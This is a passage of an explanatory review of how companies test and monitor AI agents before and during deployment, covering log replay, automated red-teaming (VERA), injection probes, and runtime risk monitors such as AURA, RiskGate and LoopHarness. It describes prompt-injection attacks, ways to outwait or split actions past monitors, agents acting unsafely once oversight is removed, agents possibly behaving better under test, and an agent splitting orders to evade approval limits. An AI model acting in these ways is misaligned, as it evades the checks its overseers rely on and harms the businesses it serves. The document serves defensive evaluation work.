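The stricter gate would not have blocked anything in 387 harmful episodes. Another 23 had already done harm before a block at their last step, and 2,837 would have continued after a refusal. If all 2,837 had ended in harm, the harm rate would have been 3,247 out of 7,200, or 0.451. In the reruns, 730 of them did, which gives a rate of 1,140 out of 7,200, or 0.158.

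The researchers decided in advance to approve a gate only if 95% confidence bounds put harm at 0.25 or less and task success at 0.37 or more. They could not decide either case from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved the stricter gate and rejected the looser one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Counting every refusal as a stop puts harm under the looser gate at 0.2445, so a company relying on that figure would have approved a gate with a live harm rate of 0.288, above the 0.25 limit.

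In all four of the team's comparisons of this kind, live harm was higher than the estimate, by 0.001 to 0.008. The differences fell within margins set beforehand, but a company whose estimate lies just under its limit should leave some room for them, because live harm could exceed the limit.

What the team logged also made a large difference. With 300 episodes and a record of harm at each step, the team could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm to 0.064 or less. Without that record, the certified ceiling rose to 0.159, because the harm in any episode the gate would have stopped might have happened before the stop. Adding more episodes does not fix this. For the procurement agent, the company should log the result of each payment next to the monitor's score from the first day, as well as whether the episode ended badly.

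Replay is less informative for retry gates when episodes are longer, because each extra step gives the old and new gates another chance to differ. When episodes could last 40 steps, the share of episodes in which the gates agreed at every step fell to 0.57, and the log alone narrowed the harm rate only to between 0.043 and 0.473.

A new model is a much bigger change than a new gate. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged episodes with the same inputs and random seeds (numbers that fix a model's random choices), the original model reproduced all of them, but a different model reproduced none. Replay therefore could not establish how the new model would behave, and it would need fresh tests from the first step. A new prompt may well have a similar effect, since it changes the text the model reads at every step.

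In another experiment, one agent worked for up to seven steps, and a second agent then took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of 1,600 such handoffs, but in 17.8% of tests that began with clean files. When tests began with a saved copy of the first agent's files, the rate was just under 12%, close to the live result. Testing with clean files overstated the risk here, but it could just as well understate the risk in a different handoff. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of handoffs, more than four times the rate expected if their violations were independent, which bears on whether agents can be assessed one at a time.

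The team also tested the effect of telling an agent about a stopping gate. The gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes when the agent's instructions mentioned it, compared with 153 when they didn't. Harm occurred in 10 episodes in each group. The experiment cannot show whether the agent anticipated the gate or merely reacted to different wording, but either way, predictions from the old logs underestimated the number of stops. An agent that recognises tests and behaves better in them could cause a much larger error.

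These results come from agents that did not try to evade oversight. All of them ran on models from one open-weight family, in two environments, the command-line sandbox and a simulated airline booking service. The harm rates were far higher than a company would tolerate in a payment system. Agreement to within 0.015 is impressive when the harm rate is 0.165, but it would be of little use for assessing an agent that goes wrong in one episode out of 200.

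### Where the tests come from

Logs contain only what has already happened to an agent, so someone must devise tests for situations it has not yet faced. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work with VERA, a three-stage system described in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*.

1. A language model searches the research literature and sorts what it finds into risks, attack methods and environments such as email or payments. It adds a category only when at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, and it merges categories that differ only in name.
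2. Another step combines one item from each list into a concrete goal, such as exposing passwords through a code-hosting service. For each goal, a model writes one program that sets up the starting conditions and another, the verifier, that checks whether the violation took place. VERA then reuses both programs unchanged, so every version of an agent faces the same case.
3. An attacking agent talks to the agent under test in a sandbox for up to ten turns. If the agent refuses a request, the attacker rewords it or splits it into smaller parts.

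The team drew 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments from about 800 papers. Combining these gave 39,078 candidate goals, and the team kept 1,600 as working tests. Each test comes in three forms: one without an attack, one in which the attacker writes the user's messages, and one in which the attacker can also alter the results that tools return.

An agent may refuse a request after it has already sent the money, or agree to a harmful request and then do nothing. VERA's verifier therefore checks the state of the environment first, such as the account balance or the outgoing mail. If that is inconclusive, it checks the tool calls. It relies on the agent's words only when the words themselves are the harm, as when the agent reveals a password. VERA may miss some violations because it records a failure without running the verifier whenever the attacking agent reports that it failed.

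Feng and colleagues tried VERA on Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, four software frameworks that turn a model into an agent. On average, attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker wrote the user's messages and in 93.9% when it could also alter tool results. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced.

These figures do not measure how likely a dishonest supplier is to subvert the procurement agent. VERA's attacker speaks as the user and has ten turns to find an approach that works, while a supplier may have to rely on one contract. The team also attributes the gap between the attacker's success rate and the agents' 70.5% completion rate on ordinary tasks to the attacker's adaptability. That comparison proves little, because an ordinary task succeeds only if every part is right, while an attack needs just one violation.

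Such high rates make changes hard to test. An agent that already fails nine tests in ten can fail only a few more, so its overall score would hardly change if a new prompt made it more vulnerable. A company would learn more by tracking which tests its agent still passes.

Turning a company's own incidents into tests takes less work. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records a run at each point where a repeat could turn out differently: a call to the model, a call to a tool or a choice between paths. After an incident, engineers can replay the recording, running new code at the points they choose and using the recorded results for the rest.

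In one example, an agent mistakes a sum of money for a number of shares. Asked for a trade of about $1,000, it sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. An engineer adds a limit to the trading tool and tests it by replaying the incident. The replay takes the model's mistaken order from the recording but runs the tool for real, so the test passes only if the new limit blocks the sale. A simpler test that replayed every step from the recording would return the original sale whether or not the limit existed.

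Chawla and Koul checked this on six recorded incidents. In all six, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. They then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. Their tests caught 51 of these, while tests that replayed every step caught none. Of the 141 faults their tests missed, 110 made no difference to the tool's behaviour on the recorded input. The other 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action, so the tests caught every fault that let the recorded action through.

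The benchmark is small, however, and its authors made it themselves. It uses simulated models, so the replays are cheap to run and perfectly repeatable, but they don't test how a live model behaves. Each recording covers only one input, so a limit that passes the test by blocking a sale of 1,000 shares might still allow a sale of 900. The approach also mainly tests the code around the model. If the company replaces the model, the recorded order no longer represents what the agent would do.

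### Comparing one version with the next

A test suite produces thousands of results, and someone has to use them to judge whether the new version is riskier. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, do this by scoring risk at several points inside an agent's workflow.

They give the example of a research assistant that reads a poisoned document containing an instruction to put a malicious link in its report. If the link does not appear, a tester who sees only the final report cannot tell, for example, whether the search missed the document or the model ignored the instruction. The team therefore uses an "injection probe" to place the hostile text directly into the search results. Evaluation probes at later stages then score the attack's effect from 0 to 1. Engineers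 can repeat the test on each version to see at which stage the risk has risen or fallen.

In their main case study, the team wrote 22 attack scenarios for NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. They paired each scenario with 21 attacks and ran every pair five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. With three evaluation probes per run, this gave 6,930 scores.

The injection probe skips the search, so its score measures what happens once hostile text has arrived, not how often it would arrive. The assistant also follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it remains unclear how well the method works for an agent that chooses its own tools. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a new model can make a carefully written attack useless. A company that reuses old attacks could mistake the resulting drop in score for an improvement in safety, but if it writes new attacks for each version, it is no longer giving each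 version the same test.

A risk score also doesn't measure usefulness. Suppose a company tells its research assistant to disregard any instructions in retrieved documents, and the score halves. The new wording may have stopped attacks, or it may have made the assistant ignore legitimate material such as a clinical guideline, which consists largely of instructions. The company also needs to test the assistant on ordinary tasks and set a minimum success rate, as Zhao and colleagues did with their gates.

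Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler comparison. RADE, or risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, is a framework for weighing a system's usefulness against its costs and risks. It includes a measure of drift between one version, *t*, and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the share of requests for which the outcome type changes. If 1,000 test invoices go through both versions of the procurement agent and 30 get a different type of outcome, *D* is 3%. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes, but the comparison shows the company which 30 invoices to inspect.

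Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic *D* cannot detect a change in content when the outcome type stays the same. If both versions approve a payment but the new one sends it to a different bank account, *D* does not change. They recommend also scoring correctness and testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh, different set. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

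Two runs of the same version can produce different outcomes, so the company should first compare repeated runs of the baseline to see how much disagreement is normal. Small drifts can also add up from version to version, so it should compare each new version with the approved baseline as well as with the previous version.

### The cost of testing everything

Critics object that no company can afford a full safety test every time somebody edits a sentence. In VERA, running 1,600 tests in three forms takes 4,800 runs, and the median run used 155,000 input tokens (the word fragments that models read). The total is roughly 740 million tokens, or more, since some runs were far longer. At an illustrative price of $3 per million, this would cost at least $2,200, not counting the time people spend studying the failures. That is affordable for a new model but hard to justify for a corrected spelling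 mistake.

However, the amount of testing can depend on how much of the old evidence still applies after the change. This doesn't require going back to guessing which changes matter.

| Change | What old evidence can settle | What needs new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter stopping gate | All episodes, if the log records when harm occurred and the company declares a stop value | None, apart from checks on the assumptions |
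| Retry gate | Episodes in which it would have blocked nothing | Episodes that continue after a refusal, from saved states |
| Repaired or rewritten tool | Whether the new code handles recorded requests safely | How the model responds to results it has not seen before |
| New prompt | Probably little, because the model reads different text from the start | Most of the test suite |
| New model | Whether the surrounding code still blocks recorded mistakes | The full test suite |

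Replaying recorded incidents takes almost no time. Chawla and Koul ran all six of their tests in 3.6 milliseconds with simulated models, so a company could run hundreds of such tests after every edit. Any step that calls a real model would take longer and cost more.

Targeted reruns also save money on agent calls, but only if the log already exists. In the experiment with two retry gates, the reruns used 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live, and about half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have led to the same decisions. If the calls that produced the log are counted, however, the smaller live test would have used fewer. Saved states also take up an average of 61 megabytes per episode. AGENT-RISK therefore suits companies that keep detailed logs anyway and expect to adjust their gates often.

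### Changes that nobody announces

A company can test a change before release only if it knows about the change, and suppliers can change tools or models without notice. The company can reduce this problem by requiring fixed versions in its contracts and blocking any tool whose description has changed. It can also run a small set of tests every day, whether or not anyone has reported a change.

A daily test detects changes in behaviour much better than changes in risk. If the company tests 50 requests with normally stable outcomes each day, and an unannounced update alters the outcome of 5% of such requests, the daily test has about a 92% chance of showing at least one difference. But if the update doubles the harm rate from 1% to 2%, detecting the increase would require the 2,300 runs calculated earlier, which take more than six weeks at 50 a day. The company should therefore run the full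 suite if it finds an unexplained difference, and should not take an unchanged result as proof that the risk is the same.

A company that runs its own model can use a more sensitive check, which is to replay logged episodes and compare the results. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the original model reproduced every logged episode when given the same inputs, seeds and settings, while changing the numerical routines or their precision altered almost all of the episodes. A nightly replay could expose such a change within hours, though it would also flag harmless changes. Customers who use a model through a provider's online service usually cannot control those settings. Replay also cannot cover a supplier's agent that receives a handoff, because its owner can replace the model between messages.

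## The view that risk should be scored while the agent runs

An agent can pass every test before release, stay within its permissions and still do harm. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour. Only transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval, so software that checks one request at a time has no reason to refuse any of these, though they total $24,000. A thief could do the same with version 2 of the procurement agent by keeping every payment under £1,000.

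This kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes Doubao, a phone assistant that had permission to operate the screen for its users, with no limit on how fast it could tap. When users asked it to buy tickets in flash sales, it tapped faster than any person could. Services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly took the users for bots and froze their accounts.

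Supporters of this view conclude that a monitor has to estimate risk from the agent's current and recent actions. Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions. They imagine an agent that runs another program and deletes vital files only if that program stops. A program that could always predict whether such an agent would delete the files could also determine whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible.

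The proof supports this view less than it seems to. It rules out perfect prediction, but software can refuse a payment of £1,001 without predicting anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that judges each step in context can't foresee everything either. The split transfers are a better argument for scoring at runtime, because the danger shows only in the sequence of transfers.

### AURA: one number for each action

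*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a framework that an agent can call before each risky step. A language model reads a description of the action and identifies the relevant circumstances, called contexts. It then scores the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk.

The core dimensions come from a comparison of 11 sets of AI governance rules and principles. Accountability appeared in all 11, transparency and fairness in 10, and privacy and human oversight in nine. A company can add dimensions for its own field, and the model can propose more for a particular action. One suggested split gives 50% of the weight to core dimensions, 40% to field-specific ones and 10% to action-specific ones.

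The overall score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_{c|d} s_{c,d}) / Σ_d u_d

Here *s* is the action's score on dimension *d* in context *c*, *u* is the dimension's weight, and *p* is the share of that weight assigned to the context. With the sample thresholds, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs a safeguard such as a confirmation, and one above 60 goes to a person.

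Suppose version 2 proposes paying a regular supplier £900. The invoice matches the contract, but the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. The numbers below are illustrative, and the two contexts count equally wherever both apply.

| Dimension | Weight | Score for the matching invoice | Score for the new bank details | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
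| Human oversight | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Fraud | 25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Reversibility | 15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Unverified payee | 10 | Does not apply | 0.9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **34** |

At a score of 34, the payment needs a safeguard, and a telephone call to the supplier would be a sensible one. But the model has to propose "unverified payee" as a dimension for this action. If it doesn't, the other five dimensions give 25 points out of a possible 90, or a score of 28, and the payment goes through automatically.

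An average can also hide a serious warning, because the payee's score has a weight of only 10% and adds at most ten points. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore compute the variance of the scores too, and recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low but the variance is high. The variance here is about 0.07, and the company would have to decide whether that counts as high. It could instead use AURA's option to set fixed rules that override the average, such as a rule that holds any payment to an unverified account.

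AURA stores past actions with their scores and safeguards. If a new action matches a stored one exactly, AURA reuses the old score. If the match is close, it rescores only the parts that differ. This saves time and money, but the old score may no longer apply. For example, if the description of a payment leaves out the bank details, this month's payment to a supplier may match last month's and be approved even if those details have changed.

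AURA sends questions to a reviewer when its scores conflict or its memory holds few similar cases, and people can inspect, change or delete anything in that memory. In the worked example, an agent is about to submit personal data to an untrusted website. The action scores 58, so the agent pauses to confirm the email address and the user's identity. If the user keeps approving such sign-ups, later low-risk ones can go ahead without confirmation.

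AURA organises judgements about risk, but Satta Chiris and Mishra report no test of whether actions with high scores cause more harm than actions with low ones, so its accuracy is unknown.

### Comparing an action with the agent's past behaviour

The split transfers would probably get past AURA if it scored each one separately. Marín and Chaudhary designed their system, RiskGate, to use the agent's history as well. Their principle is to allow an action *x* only if

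S(x) ≥ B(x) + ε, where B(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

*S* measures how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, *B* is an estimated upper bound on the risk that no single action reveals, and ε is a safety margin. The bound has three parts:

- *U*, uncertainty, grows as the agent's recent behaviour drifts from a reference period.
- *SB*, structural bias, grows when the system blocks one group of customers much more often than the rest.
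- *RG*, the "reality gap", covers actions that look harmless alone but form a harmful sequence.

RiskGate measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here *p* is the recent share of each type of action and *q* is its share in the reference period. In one example, about 69% of an agent's calls check balances, 20% transfer money and 11% manage accounts. The alarm threshold is 0.085 bits. If the shares changed to 50%, 40% and 10%, *D* would be about 0.15 bits and RiskGate would block the next action.

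The software runs a series of checks rather than computing the inequality as one sum. Any check can block an action, and no later check can reverse the block. Separately, the software averages the margins left before the limits on drift, bias and instability into a health index between −1 and 1, and projects the recent trend to estimate when the index will reach zero. If the index falls below 0.3, an automatic control tightens the thresholds. The control can never loosen them, because an attacker could learn to trigger that change and exploit it.

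Marín and Chaudhary did not measure detection rates, false alarms or delays. They worked through two attacks with assumed numbers, and in both the overall index was a poor guide. In one attack, after four of the five transfers, drift was only 0.002 bits and the index was still about 0.91. A separate sequence rule blocked the fifth transfer. It applies to three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the approval limit but together reach it. The first three transfers already fit this description, so it is odd that $19,200 leaves the account before the block.

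The other example is an agent that screens loan applications and gradually rejects more people from a minority group. At the 300th application, the index was projected to reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but bias was projected to reach its limit after only 181. Good scores for drift and stability had kept the average up. RiskGate acted in time because it also tracked bias separately. A company that builds such an index should likewise project when each measure will reach its own limit.

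### Harm spread over many loops

Many agents now work in loops. A person sets one goal, and the agent repeatedly looks for work, plans it, carries it out, checks the result and saves what it will need next time. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual safeguards reset with every loop, while the agent's memory and unfinished tasks carry over. An attacker can exploit this by spreading an attack across several loops. In one loop, the procurement agent might save a supplier's new bank details. In the next, it might save a note that the finance department has checked them, and in a third it might pay.

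A simplified calculation shows why the monitor also needs a memory. Suppose each loop adds a risk of 0.1 and the agent should halt when the total reaches 0.5. A monitor that scores each loop separately gets 0.1 every time. If it halves the running total before adding each new loop, the total goes 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, and never passes 0.2. Without any discount, the total reaches 0.5 at the fifth loop. But an undiscounted total would also eventually halt a harmless agent. If ordinary work scores 0.01 per loop, the agent stops at the fiftieth loop.

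LoopHarness, the system that Wu and colleagues built, avoids this by keeping a maximum instead of a sum:

Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, g × Rᵢ₋₁)

Here *r* is the strongest evidence of an attack in loop *i*, and *R* is the risk that carries over. The discount *g* starts below 1, so risk from earlier loops fades. Once the software detects a definite violation, such as tampering with the memory or the return of a task it had rejected, *g* becomes 1 and the retained risk never falls again. The size of a payment alone doesn't raise *R*, since it isn't evidence of an attack.

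Under this rule, five loops each scored at 0.1 leave the retained risk at 0.1. To catch harm done in small pieces, LoopHarness relies on other records, including lists of rejected tasks and a fixed budget of suspicious irreversible actions.

The ceiling on the agent's permissions drops when *R* reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the halting level, and each lower ceiling applies from the next loop. A company could set the steps so that the procurement agent first loses the power to pay, then the power to send email, and finally everything except read access.

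Wu and colleagues proved three results about such loops. One concerns attacks that look exactly like harmless work to a monitor that sees only what happens inside each loop. The monitor must flag both equally often, so to catch 90% of the attacks it would have to flag 90% of the harmless runs. A more capable model can't help, but a separate record of who authorised the new bank details can. The result holds only when the match is exact, and many real attacks leave some trace inside a loop.

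The next result is that an attacker can outwait any risk score that fades at a constant rate. If the evidence scores ρ and the gate blocks at θ or above, the gate reopens after

k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/g)⌋ + 1

loops. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and *g* = 0.7, that is two loops, however long the agent has been running.

They also bounded the expected number of irreversible actions that the operator didn't authorise:

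B + m − 1 + m/δ

*B* is the budget of suspicious actions, *m* is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one loop, and δ is the lowest chance that the system's checker catches an unauthorised action that the fixed rules let through. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is eight actions, whether the agent runs for ten loops or 10,000. If δ is 0.05, the bound is 44. The proof assumes that such a minimum chance exists, and nobody has established one for attacks in general.

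### What the loop experiments measured

Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attack episodes, each ten loops long, against each of several defences. Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of episodes under the simpler defences and in 0.1% under LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. However, each type of attack broke one rule that one part of LoopHarness enforces. When the researchers switched off that part, nearly all attacks of that type succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that the parts work as designed, but it gives much weaker evidence about how LoopHarness would handle attacks its designers did not anticipate.

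A second experiment used hidden instructions, on tasks the team had not used to tune the system. An ordinary safeguard let attacks through in 2.9% of episodes by the fifth loop and 6.2% by the tenth, while LoopHarness let none through. The ordinary safeguard's figure was still 6.2% after 20 loops. This levelling off is a useful check on the common calculation that a defence that fails 5% of the time has a better than even chance of failing at least once in 14 loops. The calculation assumes that each loop is an independent chance to fail, but a fixed rule that blocks an attack once will usually block it again.

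The team also tested the effect of waiting. After evidence scoring 0.8, a fading score fell to 0.56 in one quiet loop, and the gate blocked every attack that reached it. After a second quiet loop, the score fell to 0.392 and 97% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when the score didn't fade.

That protection can also block legitimate work, because the version Wu and colleagues tested has no way to clear the retained risk. When the attacker's only aim was to trigger the lock, the agent didn't finish all its work in any episode. Anyone who can send the procurement agent a forged authorisation could stop it from paying its suppliers. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a verified way for the operator to clear a particular risk, which means someone has to be available to do it.

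### Matching permissions to trust

Shi and colleagues would make permissions themselves depend on a running estimate. The agent may act only if trust exceeds risk by a margin:

(T_B × T_I) / R_P ≥ θ

*T_B* is trust in the information behind the action, *T_I* is trust in the planned use of tools, and *R_P* is the worst of three ratings, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the effects could spread. The software allows the action if the ratio is high, leaves the decision to a person if it is intermediate, and blocks it if the ratio is low.

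In one of their examples, an advertisement on a web page contains hidden text telling an agent to transfer money. They rate the source at 0.1 and the agent's reading of the text at 0.9, so *T_B* is 0.09. With *T_I* at 0.3 and the risk at 1.0, the ratio is 0.027, below the required 1.5. They assigned these values by hand rather than measuring them.

The example also has a flaw. Trust can't exceed 1, so a transfer with a risk of 1.0 can never reach the threshold of 1.5, however trustworthy the request. With that threshold, the formula has the same effect as a fixed rule that the agent may not transfer money by itself. That may well be a good rule, but it can be applied without calculating a score.

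The proposal is more useful for actions of moderate risk. Suppose the company rates a routine payment at 0.5. A request from an employee with trust of 0.9 gives a ratio of 1.8, while one from an unknown sender with trust of 0.3 gives 0.6, so the same payment could go ahead for the employee and stop for the unknown sender. Ordinary software can record where a request came from, so this part of the estimate depends less on a model's judgement.

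### Whether agents notice risk themselves

A separate monitor would matter less if agents reliably recognised danger and acted on it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to AURA despite its name, tested whether they do. The researchers took 157 records of agents using tools and cut each one off just before a risky decision. By changing one circumstance at a time, such as the number of people affected, they produced 1,249 cases. They then asked 20 models for the next thought and action in each case.

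In some cases the agent could safely do what the user asked, but in others it had to refuse, ask or suggest something else.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| Other general models with downloadable weights | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

Removing oversight had a particularly large effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe once nobody could review the action before it took effect. In one example, models that had at first held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company went ahead when the user approved the transfer in advance and then became unavailable. Some of this may be obedience rather than a failure to see the risk, but the data still leaves the company.

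Models that wrote about a risk in their reasoning generally acted more safely, though not always. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted unsafely about half the time even after describing the likely consequences. A monitor should therefore score the proposed action, and not assume that an agent will stop because its reasoning mentions a risk. The cases contained no attackers. Shang and colleagues looked only at the next step, so the rates don't apply to whole episodes. Newer models have since replaced several of those they tested.

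### What a score means

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so about 20% of the actions scored at 20% should turn out to be harmful. None of the scores above has passed this test. An AURA score of 34 is a weighted opinion, and a payment that scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 30.

A gate can work without calibration if harmful actions mostly score higher than harmless ones. The company can then use past cases, such as replayed episodes from its logs, to choose a threshold that would have stopped enough harm. But it can't put an uncalibrated score into Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, or use it to show an auditor that the chance of a large loss is below 0.05%. It also has to choose the threshold again whenever the model behind the monitor changes, because the new model may give the same payment a different score.

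Attackers make calibration even harder. A score that matches the frequency of harm in ordinary work may be far too low for a payment that an attacker has designed to look ordinary. Shi and colleagues call for measures of a model's confidence that attackers can't fake, which suggests that their own formula is far from practical use.

### Judging the judge

In many of these systems, one language model judges another, and the judge can make mistakes. Shang and colleagues compared a panel of five model judges with human reviewers on 84 actions. The panel's majority agreed with the humans on whether the action was safe in 78.6% of cases, though because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 86%. The researchers deliberately included cases that split the panel, so agreement on everyday actions may be higher. When all five judges agreed, they matched the humans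 97.4% of the time.

A company could therefore let unanimous verdicts stand and send the split ones to an employee. But five judges cost more to run than one, and they may share a weakness. Wu and colleagues tested a checker that was the same model as the agent. Attack success stayed at 0.1%, because fixed rules provided most of the protection, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 96.9% to 92.9%. When an attacker who knew the defence tried 18 variations, LoopHarness's lowest rate of countering the attempts was 51% when the checker was a different model from the agent and 39% when it was the same model. None of those attacks achieved its final aim, so the other safeguards again made up for the checker's weakness.

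### Delay and false alarms

Each check takes time, but few of these proposals report how much. Wu and colleagues reported how many calls LoopHarness makes, but not how long they take. Its final checker makes at most one call per loop. In an episode of ten loops, the whole system made about 1.5 calls to its more expensive checking model, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary safeguard alone. A minute's delay is harmless for an agent that pays invoices, but if an agent makes 200 tool calls in a task, a two-second check on each would add nearly seven minutes. The company would probably check only the calls that change something.

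False alarms are a bigger problem, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the procurement agent makes 1,000 payments in five weeks and five are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful payments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will raise about 54 alarms, of which four or five are real. An employee who finds nothing wrong with 11 out of 12 flagged payments may soon start approving them without checking. If the monitor flags only 0.5% of harmless payments, about half its alarms are real.

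Marín and Chaudhary aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 1% across their two drift checks. They set the thresholds by simulating 5,000 samples of normal behaviour in which each action is independent of the last. Real invoices arrive in batches at the end of the month, so the actual rate could be higher. Their sequence rule would also flag a supplier who sends three honest invoices for £400 each, because the total exceeds the £1,000 limit.

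Their design is also inconsistent about which mistake is worse. They describe it as preferring false alarms to missed harm, but the part that learns the drift threshold deducts two points for a false alarm and one for a missed problem. This pushes the threshold towards missing more problems. That part also learns slowly, since a company may not find out for months whether a payment was fraudulent.

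None of these studies measured how employees respond to a stream of alarms. This matters especially for AURA because it can learn from a person's approvals. If the employee has stopped reading the alarms, AURA will store careless approvals as evidence that such payments are safe and may stop asking about them. A control that can only become stricter avoids this problem, but its false alarms build up until someone steps in. With either design, the company should regularly give the employee a few payments it knows are bad. If the employee approves them, the human check has stopped working, and the company should reassess the agent without it.

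## The view that the whole system of agents must be assessed

Suppose a company builds a second agent to check version 3's payments, and tests show that each agent makes the right decision on 99% of invoices. If their errors were independent, a bad payment would get past both only once in 10,000 invoices. But both agents run on the same model, which misreads one supplier's discount terms, so the checker approves the incorrect payments that version 3 makes to that supplier. Each test result was correct, but neither test measured how often both agents are wrong on the same invoice.

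Agents can share memory and tools as well as a model. One false bank account in a shared memory misleads every agent that reads it, and a faulty currency converter gives every agent that uses it the same wrong figure. Agents also tend to trust each other's output. People who hold this view would therefore assess the agents and their connections as one system. They can point to the relay experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which two agents both broke the rules more than four times as often as would be expected if their violations were independent.

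### Six ways a group of agents can fail

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, put the argument in one sentence: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. It covers agents that a single organisation controls, in four settings:

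- A single agent carries out a task from start to finish.
- An orchestrator splits up a job and gives the parts to specialist agents, which usually can't see the whole task.
- A swarm of agents works on one shared problem with nobody in charge.
- A task force consists of long-running agents with separate jobs, such as staffing, finance and IT, that deal with each other when their work overlaps.

The team considers a single agent highly exposed to only one of the report's six failure modes, cascading reliability failures, and a task force highly exposed to all six. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The examples below come from the report and are hypothetical.

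| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 on a chart. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries to match. |
| Communication failures | An agent that runs a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. |
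| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme. |
| Conformity bias | One agent on a marketing panel pushes social media, the others fall in line, and the plan omits better channels. |
| Deficient theory of mind (failure to allow for what other agents know or will do) | One agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, so the consoles don't sell. |
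| Mixed motives | A cash-flow agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so a stock-control agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look identical from outside, since in both cases all the agents agree and are wrong, but they need different remedies. Conformity should weaken if each agent has to answer before it sees the others' answers. In monoculture collapse, the agents share a blind spot and would still give the same wrong answer, so the company would need a different model or a human check.

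### Simulation and its limits

Reid and colleagues rely mainly on simulation for testing before deployment. Testers run the real agents, with the prompts, memory and tools they will have once deployed, in a virtual company whose stock and bank balance respond to their actions. The agents need to interact for many rounds because an agent's behaviour depends on what it has already read. Testers can then cut a message channel, break a tool, add a malfunctioning agent or reword a prompt without changing its meaning. The team recommends these interventions for finding rare failures that ordinary runs might never produce.

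Critics object that a virtual company may not behave like the real one, and Reid and colleagues largely agree. Short runs can miss behavior that agents develop over weeks, and tidy inputs can hide problems that agents have with messy documents. A very detailed simulation may look realistic but still not match the company that relies on it. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the testers have less confidence in the simulation. With a factor of five, a rate of 2% becomes 10%.

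The choice of factor is a matter of judgement, and if the simulation shows no failures, the method gives a harm rate of zero, because five times zero is zero. Multiplying the upper bound on the harm rate would be safer. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the company would plan for 5%.

The team also advises moving in stages from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then a small pilot, and then full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous one, someone should find out why before going further. Even a pilot can mislead, because employees who watch the agents closely may correct misunderstandings that nobody will notice in full use.

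Once the agents are in use, the company can study their actions, messages and memory. The agents' explanations of their actions are weaker evidence, because a model can generate a plausible reason that had little to do with what it did. If the company uses a language model to review the logs, it should compare the model's verdicts with those of human reviewers, and repeat the comparison whenever the tasks, models or connections change.

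All this advice concerns validity, meaning whether a test supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The report distinguishes five kinds of validity, illustrated here with questions about the procurement agent.

| Kind of validity | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the simulated suppliers include confused and dishonest ones? |
| Criterion | Did earlier agents that scored well also make fewer bad payments in service? |
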